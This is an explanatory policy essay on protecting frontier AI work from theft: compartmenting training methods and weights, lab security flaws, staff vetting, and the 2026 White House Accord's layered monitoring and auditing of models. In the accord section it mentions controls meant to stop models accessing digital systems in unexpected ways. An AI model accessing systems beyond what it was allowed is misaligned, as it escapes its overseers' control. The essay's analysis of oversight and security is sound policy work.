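### One secure national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with over 100 specialists about how the government might back a single project to build AI far more capable than people. The Harris brothers, who run the AI and national security company Gladstone AI, believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

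In their plan, AI companies would do the technical work, because most of the specialists doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. A government department, probably Energy, would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Cleared contractors would staff new data centres far from cities. Several teams had studied upgrading an existing data centre and reached the preliminary conclusion that they could not bring it up to the necessary standard.

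The project would be kept at one site for security as well as convenience. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between computers at several sites would be too vulnerable, even on dedicated cables. Encryption might help, but the brothers suspect that someone has broken RSA, a widely used method, or soon will, though they say they have no private information about this. Two sites could avoid RSA by exchanging secret keys by courier, so the risk of eavesdropping is a weak argument for using one site, but an attacker could still stop the work by cutting a cable.

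Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a similar project under direct government control, without endorsing or opposing it. Her plan also divides the safety researchers into teams, one for each line of research, but only so that they can try many approaches at once. The teams would meet regularly to discuss their results.

She is more concerned that warnings travel quickly. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing used for a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. Her example is CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

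Strict compartments would work against this. Someone who sees only one part of a model's development may not recognise a danger that comes from how the parts combine. A foundry doesn't have this problem, because it can make the front end of a chip correctly without knowing what the chip is for.

### A plan that divides model and data

One Pentagon plan would separate what a company knows from what the government knows. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the department wants to train copies of companies' models on classified data in a secure data centre. The department would remain the sole owner of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

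As with the military GPS chip, this protects the Pentagon's secrets from the company, but the finished model still sits in one place.

It also creates a new kind of leak. Intelligence agencies limit each person to the compartments their work requires, but a model trained on several compartments could output the contents of any of them. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this risk about a model that the whole department might use. The Pentagon would need either separate models or a reliable way to remove a subject for particular users. Removable modules could offer such a way, but researchers have so far tested them only on fairly small models.

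### Protecting methods before weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that training methods need strong protection years before weights do. Stolen weights from GPT-4, then a leading model, would soon be outdated, but the laboratories were already inventing the methods for much stronger models. He estimated that stealing those methods could help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

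Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. In the brothers' hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to build with public methods would cost $1 billion for someone who stole the insight.

A chip layout is much easier to divide than a training method. The layout is a huge file that nobody could memorise, and its owner can cut it at a chosen layer and know exactly what each foundry receives. A training method may be a few sentences long, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

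Aschenbrenner still thinks laboratories can keep such secrets. In his view, thousands of people across the industry had access to the most important ones, but probably only dozens at any laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough. The laboratory could vet and monitor those people and separate them from everyone else. He points out that some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an hour's conversation could destroy their advantage.

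Reducing the number of people who know a secret is not the same as cutting it into parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a probability $q$ of 0.5% of leaking what they know in a given year, independently of the others. If $n$ people know the whole secret, the chance of a leak is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a secret is split into three parts, each useless without the other two, and a different group of ten people knows each part, a thief needs a leak from every group. If each person leaks independently with probability $q$, the chance of that is $(1-(1-q)^{10})^3$.

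| Who knows the secret | Chance that a thief gets all of it within a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people know everything | 99% |
| 30 people know everything | 14% |
| Three groups of 10 know one part each | 0.01% |

Aschenbrenner's proposal corresponds to the middle row, and split manufacturing is meant to achieve the last. The last is seldom possible with AI methods, because their parts are useful separately. Harris and Harris mention three techniques that together made the Chinese developer DeepSeek's training more than ten times as efficient. A rival could adopt any one of them without knowing the others. DeepSeek also published all three, and secrecy at one laboratory cannot stop another from discovering and publishing the same idea.

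Some work is easier to divide. The people who prepare training data, for example, do not need to know how the reinforcement learning works. But someone has to combine the pieces and find out why a training run failed, and that person needs to see most of the pieces. Split manufacturing has the same limit, since the chip's designers keep the full netlist.

AI tools may further weaken the separation between teams. Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their code by February 2025. If one coding assistant can read every team's files, anyone who gains control of it can read them too. A compartmented laboratory would have to restrict its AI systems' access as strictly as its staff's.

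### Walling off researchers

Labs can restrict access to model weights more easily than access to ideas. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's security scale, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most laboratory work does not need direct access to the full weights of the newest model. Researchers can send the model questions and run experiments on it without being able to copy the file. He thinks the strictest rules need to cover only the small groups who work on the weights directly.

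Accounts of actual security practice have been less reassuring. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind's own safety framework placed its security in 2024 at the lowest of five levels, though he thought it might still be the best in the industry. An unnamed former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws at the company. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed. He said OpenAI had left both unfixed for months after learning of them, and he did not know whether it had fixed them since. Other researchers told Harris and Harris in 2025 that security at the leading laboratories had improved somewhat, but not enough to stop a determined state.

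If these accounts are right, the laboratory itself is the weak point, just as Coleman's panel rated design among the riskiest stages for chips. But the accounts come from critics and unnamed insiders, and the companies may have tightened access since.

Clearing the staff would be difficult. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China and says an ordinary government background check can take months or years. Harris and Harris suggest using faster private checks and expanding a programme that lets US national laboratories hire foreigners. They also want an executive order that would allow companies to dismiss people who fail the checks.

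Many researchers might refuse to work under such conditions. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris expect many of the best to accept isolation because they see the work as a calling. Nobody has tested either prediction. The original Manhattan Project moved scientists to Los Alamos, but it did not have to compete with rich private companies for them.

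Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner admits that a 10% slowdown could hurt one laboratory against its competitors. But if all American laboratories accepted it, he argues, the country would still advance at 90% of its former speed and keep the results to itself. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, calls this a market failure that the government should correct, because any company that pays for enough security on its own risks falling behind. Both arguments require a rule that binds every laboratory.

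### The White House Accord

The leading companies have accepted voluntary rules on a different matter, the oversight of their models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers.

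On 3 December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

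The companies have not promised a deadline for the auditors' work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, limits which employees may see weights or research. The controls are partly meant to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Accreditation for chip suppliers, by contrast, covers staff clearances and the chain of custody. A laboratory could apparently satisfy the accord's auditors even if hundreds of its employees could copy the weights. The auditors may also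 need to see confidential material, in which case more people could leak it.

### A small customer with legal powers

The Pentagon was too small a customer to keep IBM making chips, and the government has a similar problem as a customer for AI. SecureAI would apply only to companies that wanted federal business, and Mitch and colleagues warn that developers might stay away if its terms were too strict. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for a national project alone. They cite forecasts that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget.

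The government's dealings with Anthropic show how dependent it can become on a supplier. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until the company and the Pentagon had a dispute. Even while it was approved, Claude ran on secure systems from Palantir and Amazon Web Services.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that new federal purchasing standards ask for "irrevocable government use rights", and interprets this as a demand for models that a supplier cannot take back. Such a right could be more useful for a model than for a chip. If the government holds a copy of the weights, it can keep running the model after the company closes or changes hands, whereas it needed IBM's plants for every new batch of chips. The government would still depend on the company for newer models, and the right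 would not restrict what the company's own staff could see.

The US government has also used powers unrelated to procurement. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary for companies, according to Newsday (2026). Officials also work with industry to select "trusted partners" for early access, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains. Unlike the Trusted Foundry program, which cleared chip manufacturers, this process clears a model's users.

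The government issued an export control directive against Anthropic ten days after the order and three days after the company launched its Fable 5 model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration's approach, writes that the controls removed public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

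The government might be able to compel developers more directly. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, though lawyers disagree about how far this would work for AI without approval from Congress or the courts. A regime like SAFE-AI, backed by a new law, would not depend on the government's buying power. It could require a laboratory to restrict access to its weights, but an inspector would find it much harder to check who had heard about a new training method.
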